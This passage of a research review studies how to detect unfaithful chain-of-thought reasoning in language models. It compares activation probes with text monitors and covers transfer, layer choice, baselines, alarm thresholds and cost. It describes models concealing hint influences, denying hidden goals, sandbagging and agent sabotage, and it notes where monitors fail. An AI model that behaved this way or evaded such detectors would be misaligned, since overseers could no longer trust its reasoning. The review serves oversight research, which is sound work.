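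One warning sign is an effect that is too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned directions with patching the whole activation vector at the same place, which involves no training. When they gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a movie review, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole:

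effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

If changing the whole activation moves the log-odds by 2, and changing it along a learned direction moves them by 6, the rest of the activation must move them by −4. Training that rewards a larger effect finds directions like this. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the natural effect, most of the excess disappeared. A direction trained to make a model abandon a hint could therefore make the hint seem much more influential than it is.

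Other interventions give misleading results because they damage the model. In the November patching study, a single rotation towards c⁺ raised accuracy to at least 80%, but applying the same rotation at every generated token reduced it to 6% for both models. A different problem is that changing the activations at the answer itself can alter the answer without involving the reasoning, as in the steering experiments by Cox and colleagues.

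### From use to misreporting

Even if an intervention avoids all these problems and proves that the model used the professor's hint, the trace could still be faithful, because it might include the professor's opinion as the deciding reason. A detector of unfaithfulness therefore also has to compare what the model used with the reasons given in the trace.

In the trace that doesn't mention the professor, the model gives the hypotenuse as 15 and adds 5, 12 and 15 to get 32. Researchers would first have to show, over repeated runs, that the hint makes 32 more likely. They could then keep the trace fixed and replace the activations that carry the hint with those from an unhinted run. If the answer stays at 32, the model probably got it from the written sum, and the trace is incomplete because it leaves out why the model wrote 15. If the answer changes to 30, the hint was affecting the answer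 by a route other than the written text. To show that the stated reason is also false, they would have to change the 15 in the trace, along with its activations, and find that the model still answers 32 when the hint is present.

Lindsey and colleagues' cosine example comes closest to meeting this standard, because they showed both that the model used a division and that the trace described a different calculation.

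## Testing a detector on other tasks, models and kinds of unfaithfulness

Interventions can show that a model uses the information a probe decodes, but only for the kind of question tested. An overseer needs a detector that works on unlabelled traces, which will differ from the training examples in ways nobody planned.

### What a held-out test leaves out

Testing a probe on held-out examples shows whether it has memorised its training data, but not whether it relies on something the training and test examples share. Mirtaheri and Belkin, for example, tested their probes on new questions from the same question set, with the same type of hint in the same words. A probe that had learned how Qwen reacts to one particular sentence about an expert would pass this test but might fail when a user offers their own opinion.

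Testing a detector on new subjects doesn't always show whether it detects lying itself. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on every subject came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

Each of these checks can expose a different shortcut:

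| Check | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|
| New subject | Words or difficulty typical of one question set |
| New hint | The wording or position of one hint |
| New model | A peculiarity of one model |
| New way of producing unfaithful traces | The instruction or selection rule behind the labels |
| Baseline that sees only the question | The kind of question the model gets wrong |
| Baseline that sees only the text | The style of the trace |

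A detector is worth testing on new types of hints because models acknowledge some types much less often than others. In Young's tests, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged only 16.7% of the "consistency" hints that influenced it, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 24.2% of the professor hints that influenced it. Both rates are far below the average across models and hints.

A new model usually requires a new probe, because it may have a different number of activations and arrange its information differently. Researchers can then test only whether the same training method works on the new model. Further training of the same model can also change how well probes work. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on cases where a model abandons its own answer for the user's. The AUROC was 0.74 in the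 base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### Choosing the layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one. Suppose a model has 32 layers and none of the probes can detect unfaithfulness. On 144 test traces, half of them unfaithful, each probe's AUROC would vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 0.60. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the inflation from picking the best layer is smaller than this, but still present.

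One remedy is to choose the layer using only the training examples. Another is the shuffled-label control, with the search over layers repeated for each shuffle:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The layer that works best for one kind of example may also work poorly for another. Angdembay and colleagues found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B worked best at layer 9 for rationalisations written on request, layer 17 for hint-induced traces and layer 29 for expert-labelled wrong answers, though these positions may not be stable. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that giving a lie detector access to more layers did not always help it detect types of lie it hadn't been trained on.

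### Wrong answers in Llama, right answers in Qwen

Angdembay and colleagues applied several of these checks to the expert-labelled traces in FaithCoT-Bench. They trained separate probes for wrong and right answers, so that no probe could succeed just by detecting mistakes. For each probe, they took the activations at the last token of the response, reduced them to the 50 directions in which they varied most, and fitted a linear classifier.

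| Traces | Number | AUROC at best layer | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answers | 144 | 0.71 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right answers | 163 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, wrong answers | 126 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, right answers | 200 | 0.70 | 0.014 |

When the researchers chose the layer using only the training data, Llama's score on wrong answers fell to 0.67 and Qwen's to 0.55. They give no such figure for right answers. Llama's 0.76 on right answers is the highest score in the table, but it isn't statistically significant, because only 26 of those traces were unfaithful. Llama's probe for wrong answers carried over to new subjects to some extent, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.71 when it was trained on three of the benchmark's four subject areas and tested on the fourth.

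Angdembay and colleagues then tested each probe on the other kind of answer. Probes trained on wrong answers had an average AUROC of 0.52 on right answers in Llama and 0.57 in Qwen. Probes trained on right answers averaged 0.53 on wrong answers in Llama and 0.55 in Qwen. None of these results was significant. They hypothesize that an unfaithful error and a post-hoc justification of a right answer may be different phenomena inside a model.

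The test was too weak to show that. Finding a shared signal requires a model with a detectable signal for both kinds of answer, and the researchers had established only one in each model. The samples were also small. With 26 unfaithful traces out of 163, an AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.12, so Llama's 0.52 is compatible with a true value above 0.6. These averages also cover all layers, while the scores of 0.67 and 0.70 come from selected layers, which makes the drop look larger than it is.

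### Rationalisations written on request

The two models had only 221 unfaithful traces between them, so Angdembay and colleagues also used the two datasets they had constructed. In the first, probes distinguished rationalisations that the models were asked to write from normal solutions in all seven models. When the layer was chosen using only the training data, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to 0.79 for Gemma-4-12B. A baseline that used only features of the writing style scored between 0.47 and 0.67.

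The other set consisted of the hint-induced traces, with their silent switches to a hinted answer. Here the simple baselines came closer to the probe:

| What the classifier sees | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Activations after the question and trace | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Activations after the question only | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Style of the trace | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Text of the trace, through a small language model | 0.611 | 0.751 |

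The probe's advantage over the strongest baseline is only 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. The researchers repeated the experiment with a different hint, a note that the answer key lists a certain answer, and got almost the same scores. Because they trained new probes for this hint, the result shows that the training method works with another hint, but not that an already trained probe would.

### From constructed traces to human labels

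They then tested whether these probes could detect the unfaithful traces that experts had labelled. They did this only in Llama and Qwen, the two models with both kinds of data. The table gives the average AUROC over all layers, with p in brackets:

| Trained on | Tested on expert-labelled | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-induced traces | Wrong answers | 0.616 (0.017) | 0.484 (0.741) |
| Hint-induced traces | Right answers | 0.555 (0.108) | 0.425 (0.930) |
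| Requested rationalisations | Wrong answers | 0.431 (not significant) | – |
| Requested rationalisations | Right answers | 0.557 (0.116) | 0.517 (0.37) |

Angdembay and colleagues conclude that requested rationalisations are a poor substitute for the unfaithfulness that experts recognise, and that hint-induced traces are a better one. They planned the two tests in the first row in advance, and Llama's result remains significant after correcting for running both (p = 0.034).

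Two controls support that result. A probe given only the questions scored 0.413 on the expert-labelled wrong answers, so the difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain the transfer. A text classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, scored 0.476, though a stronger model might have found a signal in the text.

The contrast between the two kinds of training data comes entirely from wrong answers. On right answers, Llama's two probes scored 0.555 and 0.557. This surprised the researchers, since every constructed trace ends in a right answer and one would therefore expect a match there. They suggest that in both the hint-induced traces and the unfaithful errors, the written steps did not produce the answer the model would have reached alone. For the expert-labelled traces, this is only an interpretation.

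The positive result is also fragile. When the researchers skipped the reduction to 50 directions and rescaled the activations to suit the test data, the average fell from 0.616 to between 0.56 and 0.57, about half as far above chance. They call the result robust because the score for requested rationalisations was still lower, at 0.45. When they kept only the 47 hint-induced traces from problems that Llama had failed twice more without the hint, the average was 0.596 and no longer significant (p = 0.078).

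Training on hint-induced traces from logic questions instead of mathematics reversed the pattern. The probes no longer transferred in Llama (0.429 in the same subject) but did in Qwen, with an average of 0.553 (p = 0.046). This result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. There was no clear way to predict which training data would suit which model, and a developer would need expert labels to find out.

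### Reading a stored trace again

Angdembay and colleagues fed the finished traces into compressed copies of the models and applied these probes to the copies' activations, rather than to the activations that produced the traces. The copies store each weight in 4 bits so that they fit on small graphics cards. Compression changes the activations somewhat, and it isn't clear how closely the copies match the models that wrote the benchmark's traces.

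For the constructed traces, the researchers also left out the hint or the instruction. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has received, so anything the probe detected must have come from the question and the trace. The omission prevents the probe from succeeding by recognising the hint, but it also removes the main advantage of a white-box detector, which is access to influences that the trace leaves out. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, by contrast, read activations from runs with the hint still in the prompt, so the transfer results are little evidence of how well probes of that kind would transfer.

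### Evidence from lie detection

Researchers who build lie detectors have a similar problem, because the easiest way to collect lies is to ask for them. Kirch, Dower and colleagues studied this in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025). "Off-policy" text is text that the monitored model did not produce in the normal way. Angdembay and colleagues reported that probes performed worse when they were trained on such text or tested on a different kind of data from their training data. Kirch and colleagues predicted that current deception probes may fail when monitoring a model's own output.

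A requested rationalisation is a borderline case because the model writes it, but in response to an instruction that is not included in the probe's input and would not occur in normal use.

Detectors trained on instructed examples can, however, work on spontaneous ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. A probe trained on instructed lies detected the spontaneous ones with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Training on spontaneous lies and testing on instructed ones gave an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999.

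The weakness of training on instructed examples was much clearer when the probe also had to name the type of deception. It recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler signs, so a probe that can find them can also find the more obvious signs of instructed deception. Transfer was probably easier than it would be in practice, because both sets of prompts gave a scenario and stated a fact for the model to report or hide.

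*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions fail to detect a harder set of lies in Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. Only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself detects them.

### How much depends on the random seed

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested how stable faithfulness detectors are. They changed traces in ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as rewording or translating them, and counted how often a detector's verdict changed. They also trained each detector four times with different random seeds, which determine settings such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Their own detector, SIFT, uses measures of how activations change between layers and between steps.

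They report that every existing detector lost at least 0.15 AUROC on new data, and that random seeds caused over 80% of the instability. Their detailed results don't support either claim in general:

| | Ordinary probe | Attention-based detector | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on familiar data | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| New subject | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| New model | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| New language | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
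| Share of changed verdicts due to seeds (%) | 30 | 82 | 27 |

The ordinary probe lost more than 0.15 only when the language changed. The figure of over 80% applies to one of the six detectors. For the other five, most of the instability came from changes to the traces, which is the opposite of the headline claim.

There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. The share due to seeds is exactly 30.0% for four quite different detectors, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The paper also reports scores for SIFT on Claude-3 and GPT-4o, although SIFT needs activations and the developers of those models don't release them. Mohammad and colleagues describe 750 questions in one place and four sets of 250, or 1,000 in total, in another. These numbers shouldn't count as evidence about how well detectors transfer. Retraining a detector with several seeds and checking whether the versions give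 the same classifications is still a sensible test that takes few resources.

### No common sign, or too few examples

Probes might fail on new kinds of unfaithfulness because models have no single internal sign of it. Several results support this. In Llama, the average difference between faithful and unfaithful traces had a similar direction in both constructed sets (a cosine similarity of 0.63). But the difference for requested rationalisations pointed somewhat away from the one for expert-labelled wrong answers (−0.32). CIE-Scorer, the circuit-based detector, also transferred badly to and from algebra. Steering vectors for disclosure transferred between hints, but this is weak evidence of a common sign because there was no random control.

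Alternatively, a common sign may exist that the experiments were too small or too narrow to find. Ying and colleagues argue that failed transfer between two kinds of data can't rule out a common sign. Their probes for true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on cases where Llama-3.3-70B switched to an answer suggested by a user with a claimed PhD, a set-up much like the professor hint. But a single probe trained on all their datasets did well on each one, which they take as proof that a general direction exists.

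A direction can work on every dataset without representing anything the datasets have in common, though. Suppose the residual stream had two numbers, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. Unfaithful errors raise the first number by 3, and post-hoc reasoning raises the second by 3. A probe trained on unfaithful errors uses only the first number, so its AUROC is 0.98 on those errors and 0.5 on post-hoc reasoning. A probe trained on both kinds weights the two numbers equally and scores 0.93 on each kind. That would be good enough for an overseer who has examples of every kind of unfaithfulness, but it would offer no protection against a kind that was missing from the training data.

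We can't tell from the present data which explanation is right, partly because the expert labels tend to measure how plausible a trace looks. Under either explanation, a developer can't yet assume that a probe will detect a kind of unfaithfulness it wasn't trained on. A better test would be to train a probe on all kinds of unfaithfulness but one and test it on the kind left out. Distinguishing a true AUROC of 0.6 from chance four times out of five would take about 130 unfaithful traces of that kind and 130 faithful traces, all from the same model. Among traces with right answers, FaithCoT-Bench has only 26 unfaithful ones from Llama and 48 from Qwen.

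## Comparing with a reader of the text, and setting a threshold

An overseer can describe a new kind of unfaithfulness to a text monitor in one sentence, without labelled examples, and the monitor also works on models whose weights are secret. A white-box detector is therefore worth building only if it finds unfaithfulness that a good text monitor misses, or finds it with much less compute.

### What a fair comparison requires

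Suppose that a model following a professor's hint tends to write "clearly" more often than usual. Nobody has told the text monitor about this habit. A probe trained on thousands of labelled traces can pick it up, because the activations at "clearly" differ from those at other words. The probe then beats the monitor, although it has used nothing that isn't on the page. To show that the activations hold something a reader can't get from the text, a comparison has to meet four conditions:

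| Condition | If it isn't met, the probe may win because |
|---|---|
| Same information | its activations come from a prompt the monitor never saw |
| Same labelled examples | it has learned the habits of one model on one set of questions |
| A strong monitor | the monitor reads badly |
| A classifier trained on the text alone | nobody checked whether a few telltale words were enough |

Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison with GPT-5-nano didn't meet the second condition. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of agents that leak secrets when another agent asks, lists the same problem among its limitations. It trained the probe but used its main text monitor without examples or prompt tuning. The trained text baseline in *Why2Speak* was given only the prompt, so the probes' large lead at the end of the reasoning may come from the words of the reasoning.

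The usual text-only classifier is TF-IDF, which gives each word in a trace a weight:

weight = times the word appears in the trace × log(number of traces / traces containing the word)

If "professor" appears twice in a trace and occurs in 10 of 1,000 traces, its weight is 2 × log(100), or about 9.2. A word that occurs in every trace gets a weight of zero. A linear classifier then uses these weights to predict the label. If a probe doesn't beat this classifier, the comparison shows no benefit from reading activations. Even if it does, the probe may only be making better use of the text, since the classifier ignores word order.

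In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), probes on Qwen3-8B were not clearly better than TF-IDF at detecting whether a file was locked. Both were less accurate than a program that replayed the transcript's commands.

### Nine tasks

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for comparing methods of analysing reasoning. Most of the tasks use traces from Qwen3-32B. The text monitor was GPT-5.2, which has since been superseded, and it was tested with and without a few labelled examples. The other methods were TF-IDF and three trained probes: a linear probe, an attention probe, and a probe on sparse autoencoder features.

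For the seven yes-or-no tasks, the score is

hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Guessing at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that always answers yes has a hit rate of 1 but scores 0, because it also flags every negative case. The researchers tuned each threshold on separate examples and then kept it fixed. They also tested every method on unfamiliar data, such as maths puzzles after training on other subjects.

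| Task | Result on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | Probes far ahead, with AUROCs above 0.90; monitors worse than chance |
| Will a frustrated Gemma model delete itself? | Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes ahead, mainly through better thresholds |
| How confident will the model say it was? | All near chance |
| Did the user's opinion change the answer? | Word counts held up best; probes and monitors near chance |
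| Did a professor's hint change the answer? | Attention probe ahead |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Nearly all close to chance |
| Is this trace unusually long for its question? | Monitors and the attention probe about level |
| How undecided is the model partway through? | All worse than always guessing the average |
| Which sentences should a summary keep? | No method did well |

On average over the seven yes-or-no tasks, the trained methods did slightly better than the monitors. But the trained methods include TF-IDF, which uses no activations and scored significantly above chance, as the attention probes did. So the average is better evidence that labelled examples help than that activations do. Ivanova and colleagues make a similar point and don't claim that probes monitor better than language models.

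Two of the tasks are close to detecting undisclosed influence, and their labels are better than most. In one, the researchers ran moral dilemmas from Reddit 50 times with the user's opinion and 50 times without it. They labelled an answer as influenced only if the opinion raised agreement by more than 30 percentage points and the model rarely gave that answer without it. On new dilemmas, a monitor given examples scored 0.825 and the linear probe scored 0.809. When the question was whether a comment was sarcastic, both fell to about chance.

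The model's uncertainty might explain much of what these detectors find. The researchers made the model answer after every sentence and measured how uncertain it was. A baseline that used only this uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data, which was competitive with the best methods.

In the professor task, the hint always named the correct answer. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed wrong hints, monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, since they could often succeed by checking whether the answer was right. When all hints were correct, the monitors still scored highest on familiar data, at 0.77. TF-IDF scored 0.65, about the same as the probes (0.60 to 0.66). On questions about everyday physical tasks, the attention probe scored 0.67, the monitor without examples 0.46 and TF-IDF 0.40.

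This is the best result for activations among the tasks closest to unfaithfulness, but it comes from only 20 questions. The familiar data are also hard to interpret, because the published account describes them once as exam questions and once as moral dilemmas. If they were exam questions, a detector could have used which set each question came from, since the model often followed hints on graduate-level and medical questions but rarely on the easier sets.

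### Lies that the transcript can't settle

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes in situations where they expected text monitors to fail. They were looking for statements that the model believes to be false, not for unfaithful reasoning. Their training set has 163,016 conversations in which the text shows whether the last reply is false. To score a new conversation, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the model's answer both ways, and compute

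contrast = probe's score with "Yes" − probe's score with "No"

If the scores are 3 and −1, the contrast is 4. The subtraction removes anything about the conversation that shifts both scores equally. Their strongest probes read six layers at every token of this last exchange.

The clearest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One version steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. If it denies this goal, it is lying, but the same denial from another version is true, so a monitor that reads only the denial can't tell the two apart. The probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 for the Bird Labs version and above 0.90 for five of the eight. The lowest score was 0.63, for a version trained to do badly at mathematics.

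But a much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The method uses only the model's next-token probabilities and needs no labelled examples.

An activation oracle also did about as well as the probe or better on seven of the eight versions when the researchers asked it directly whether the assistant had responded truthfully. In Denamganaï's experiment with hints, the oracle had received only a generic request. The oracle had an advantage over the probe here, though, because it read all 64 layers at every token.

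In a test similar to the hint experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose exam questions on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a note that the answer key marks a certain option. They kept answers that followed the note without mentioning it, removed the reasoning, and asked the model, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probe and the comparison of the model's own probabilities were both nearly perfect at detecting whether "Yes" would be a lie.

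This result shows less about unfaithful traces than it seems to. In the two model families the researchers checked, the removed reasoning mentioned the answer key in 98% to 100% of the deceptive cases. In one Qwen example, the model writes that it "must align my reasoning with choice D". The model left the key out of the answer shown to the user, but a monitor reading the trace would have found it. Someone who reads only the answer also has a clue, since the key usually gives a wrong option in the deceptive cases and the right one in the honest cases.

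In tests of sabotage by agents, the probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The probes' lead was larger at strict thresholds. When each detector was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

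However, the monitors saw only the agent's actions, not the system prompt that assigned its secret task or the reasoning in which the agent may say it is turning to that task. The probes read activations from runs that included the prompt. They couldn't succeed just by detecting the prompt, because it was also present during the agent's earlier, harmless steps. But they could have used details from it, such as the account number to which the agent was told to send money. These results therefore don't show that probes beat a monitor that reads the reasoning.

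### When there is no text to read

A text monitor loses its main evidence if the model doesn't write its reasoning down. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its final-layer vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word at each step. They compared written reasoning, no reasoning and two latent methods, CODI and SIM-CoT. CODI trains the vectors to lead to the answer that written reasoning would give. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each vector into a written step.

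As before, the model was Llama-3.2-1B, trained to follow hints, and the detector had to say whether a hint had changed the answer. These are the AUROCs of a probe on the answer's tokens, with the figures for familiar data worked out from the reported drops:

| Reasoning | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Commonsense, familiar | Commonsense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
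| None | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On familiar data, the probe did only slightly worse without the written reasoning. On new commonsense questions, it did much worse with latent reasoning, and for SIM-CoT it was close to guessing.

The researchers also tried to turn the latent vectors back into text. On math problems, a lens often produced numbers from the calculation. A text monitor trained on this output for CODI had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.92 for one trained on written reasoning. On commonsense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder turned every vector into the same uninformative phrase beginning with "People".

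The probe relied mostly on the answer token, so it could detect the hint's effect on the answer without any record of the reasoning steps. Its success therefore doesn't mean that it recovered the missing reasoning. Earlier studies found that removing the latent vectors doesn't lower accuracy on questions like the commonsense ones, so those vectors may contain little reasoning to recover.

### How many alarms are right

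AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfaithful traces are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It catches 40 unfaithful traces and flags 95 faithful ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms (30%) are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate of unfaithful traces, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table compares this detector with the same one at a higher base rate, and with a stricter threshold that catches half the unfaithful traces and flags 1% of the faithful ones.

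| Unfaithful traces per 1,000 | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 95 | 30 |
| 250 | 80 | 10 | 200 | 75 | 73 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 25 | 9.5 | 72 |

In FaithCoT-Bench, about 26% of the traces are unfaithful. If the rate in ordinary use is closer to 5%, a detector that looks reliable on the benchmark will be wrong about most of the traces it flags.

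The detector in this example is also better than many real ones. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful traces follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93. Angdembay and colleagues' probe for wrong answers in Llama had an AUROC of 0.67 when they chose the layer fairly. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 25% of unfaithful traces at a 10% false-alarm rate. If 5% of traces were unfaithful, about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

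Checking a trace repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a faithful trace of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

A probe's confidence also has to be adjusted for the base rate. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful traces gives a 90% probability that a new trace is unfaithful, or odds of 9 to 1. If 5% of traces are actually unfaithful, multiplying those odds by 0.05/0.95 lowers the probability to about 32%.

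A threshold chosen on one kind of data may not suit another. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs to flag 5% of honest training conversations. In the answer-key test, their main probe then flagged 0% to 7% of honest answers from most of the larger models, but 20% or more from the two smallest. An overseer should therefore set the threshold on traces from the model and the kind of work being monitored. The overseer can easily count the alarms on those traces, but must check some of them to find out how many are right.

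### What to do after an alarm

If 70% of alarms are false, one alarm isn't enough reason to discard an answer or call the model deceptive, but it can justify a further test. The simplest test is to resample, running the prompt perhaps 20 times with the suspected influence and 20 times without it. That takes 5,400 runs for the 135 flagged traces, compared with 40,000 for all 1,000. If the test confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 41 alarms would remain, and 36 of them would be correct. This would still miss the ten unfaithful traces that the detector didn't flag.

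To resample, the overseer needs a suspected influence to remove, and a probe's alarm usually doesn't identify one. The overseer may have to try several in turn, such as a user's opinion, an email or a search result. With post-hoc reasoning on an easy question, there may be nothing to remove. The overseer can then run a causal test by changing a step in the trace, or the activations behind it, and checking whether the answer changes. This takes more work, so it makes sense mainly when the answer matters.

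Human reviewers can't tell by reading a smooth trace whether the model used the reasoning in it, but they can judge whether an omission is serious. For example, it may be harmless to leave out a professor's opinion about a perimeter, but not an advertiser's email that changed a medical recommendation.

### Cost, access and scale

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Google already uses probes in production for another purpose, detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because it reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway. Because attacks are rare, Google's researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing the threshold.

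They also combined the two detectors, using the probe's score alone when it was very low or very high and sending uncertain cases to the language model. Sending 8% of the cases there gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. The same arrangement would suit detecting unfaithful reasoning, with a text monitor or a resampling test as the second stage.

The Gemini probes were sensitive to changes in the data, even with expert labels and a well-defined target. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% of those in very long prompts. A redesigned probe missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts. Detectors of unfaithfulness have less reliable labels, and nobody has tested them on ordinary traffic at this scale.

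Text monitors have practical problems too. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no verdict on 4.8% of the Qwen agent's harmless steps, either because it refused or because its provider blocked the request. If each of these counts as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is at least 4.8%, and no threshold can bring it down to 1%.

Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which for closed models usually only the developer has. Most of the probes for undisclosed influence and post-hoc reasoning were built for open models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. Boppana and colleagues' probes, which decoded answers, worked on a 671-billion-parameter model, and those in *Telling FIBS*, which detected lies and sabotage, generally improved as models grew. Size alone may therefore not be an obstacle, but neither result shows how well a probe would detect unfaithful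 traces in a frontier model. Further training of the monitored model can also weaken both probes and monitors that read the text, especially if it rewards the model for avoiding detection.
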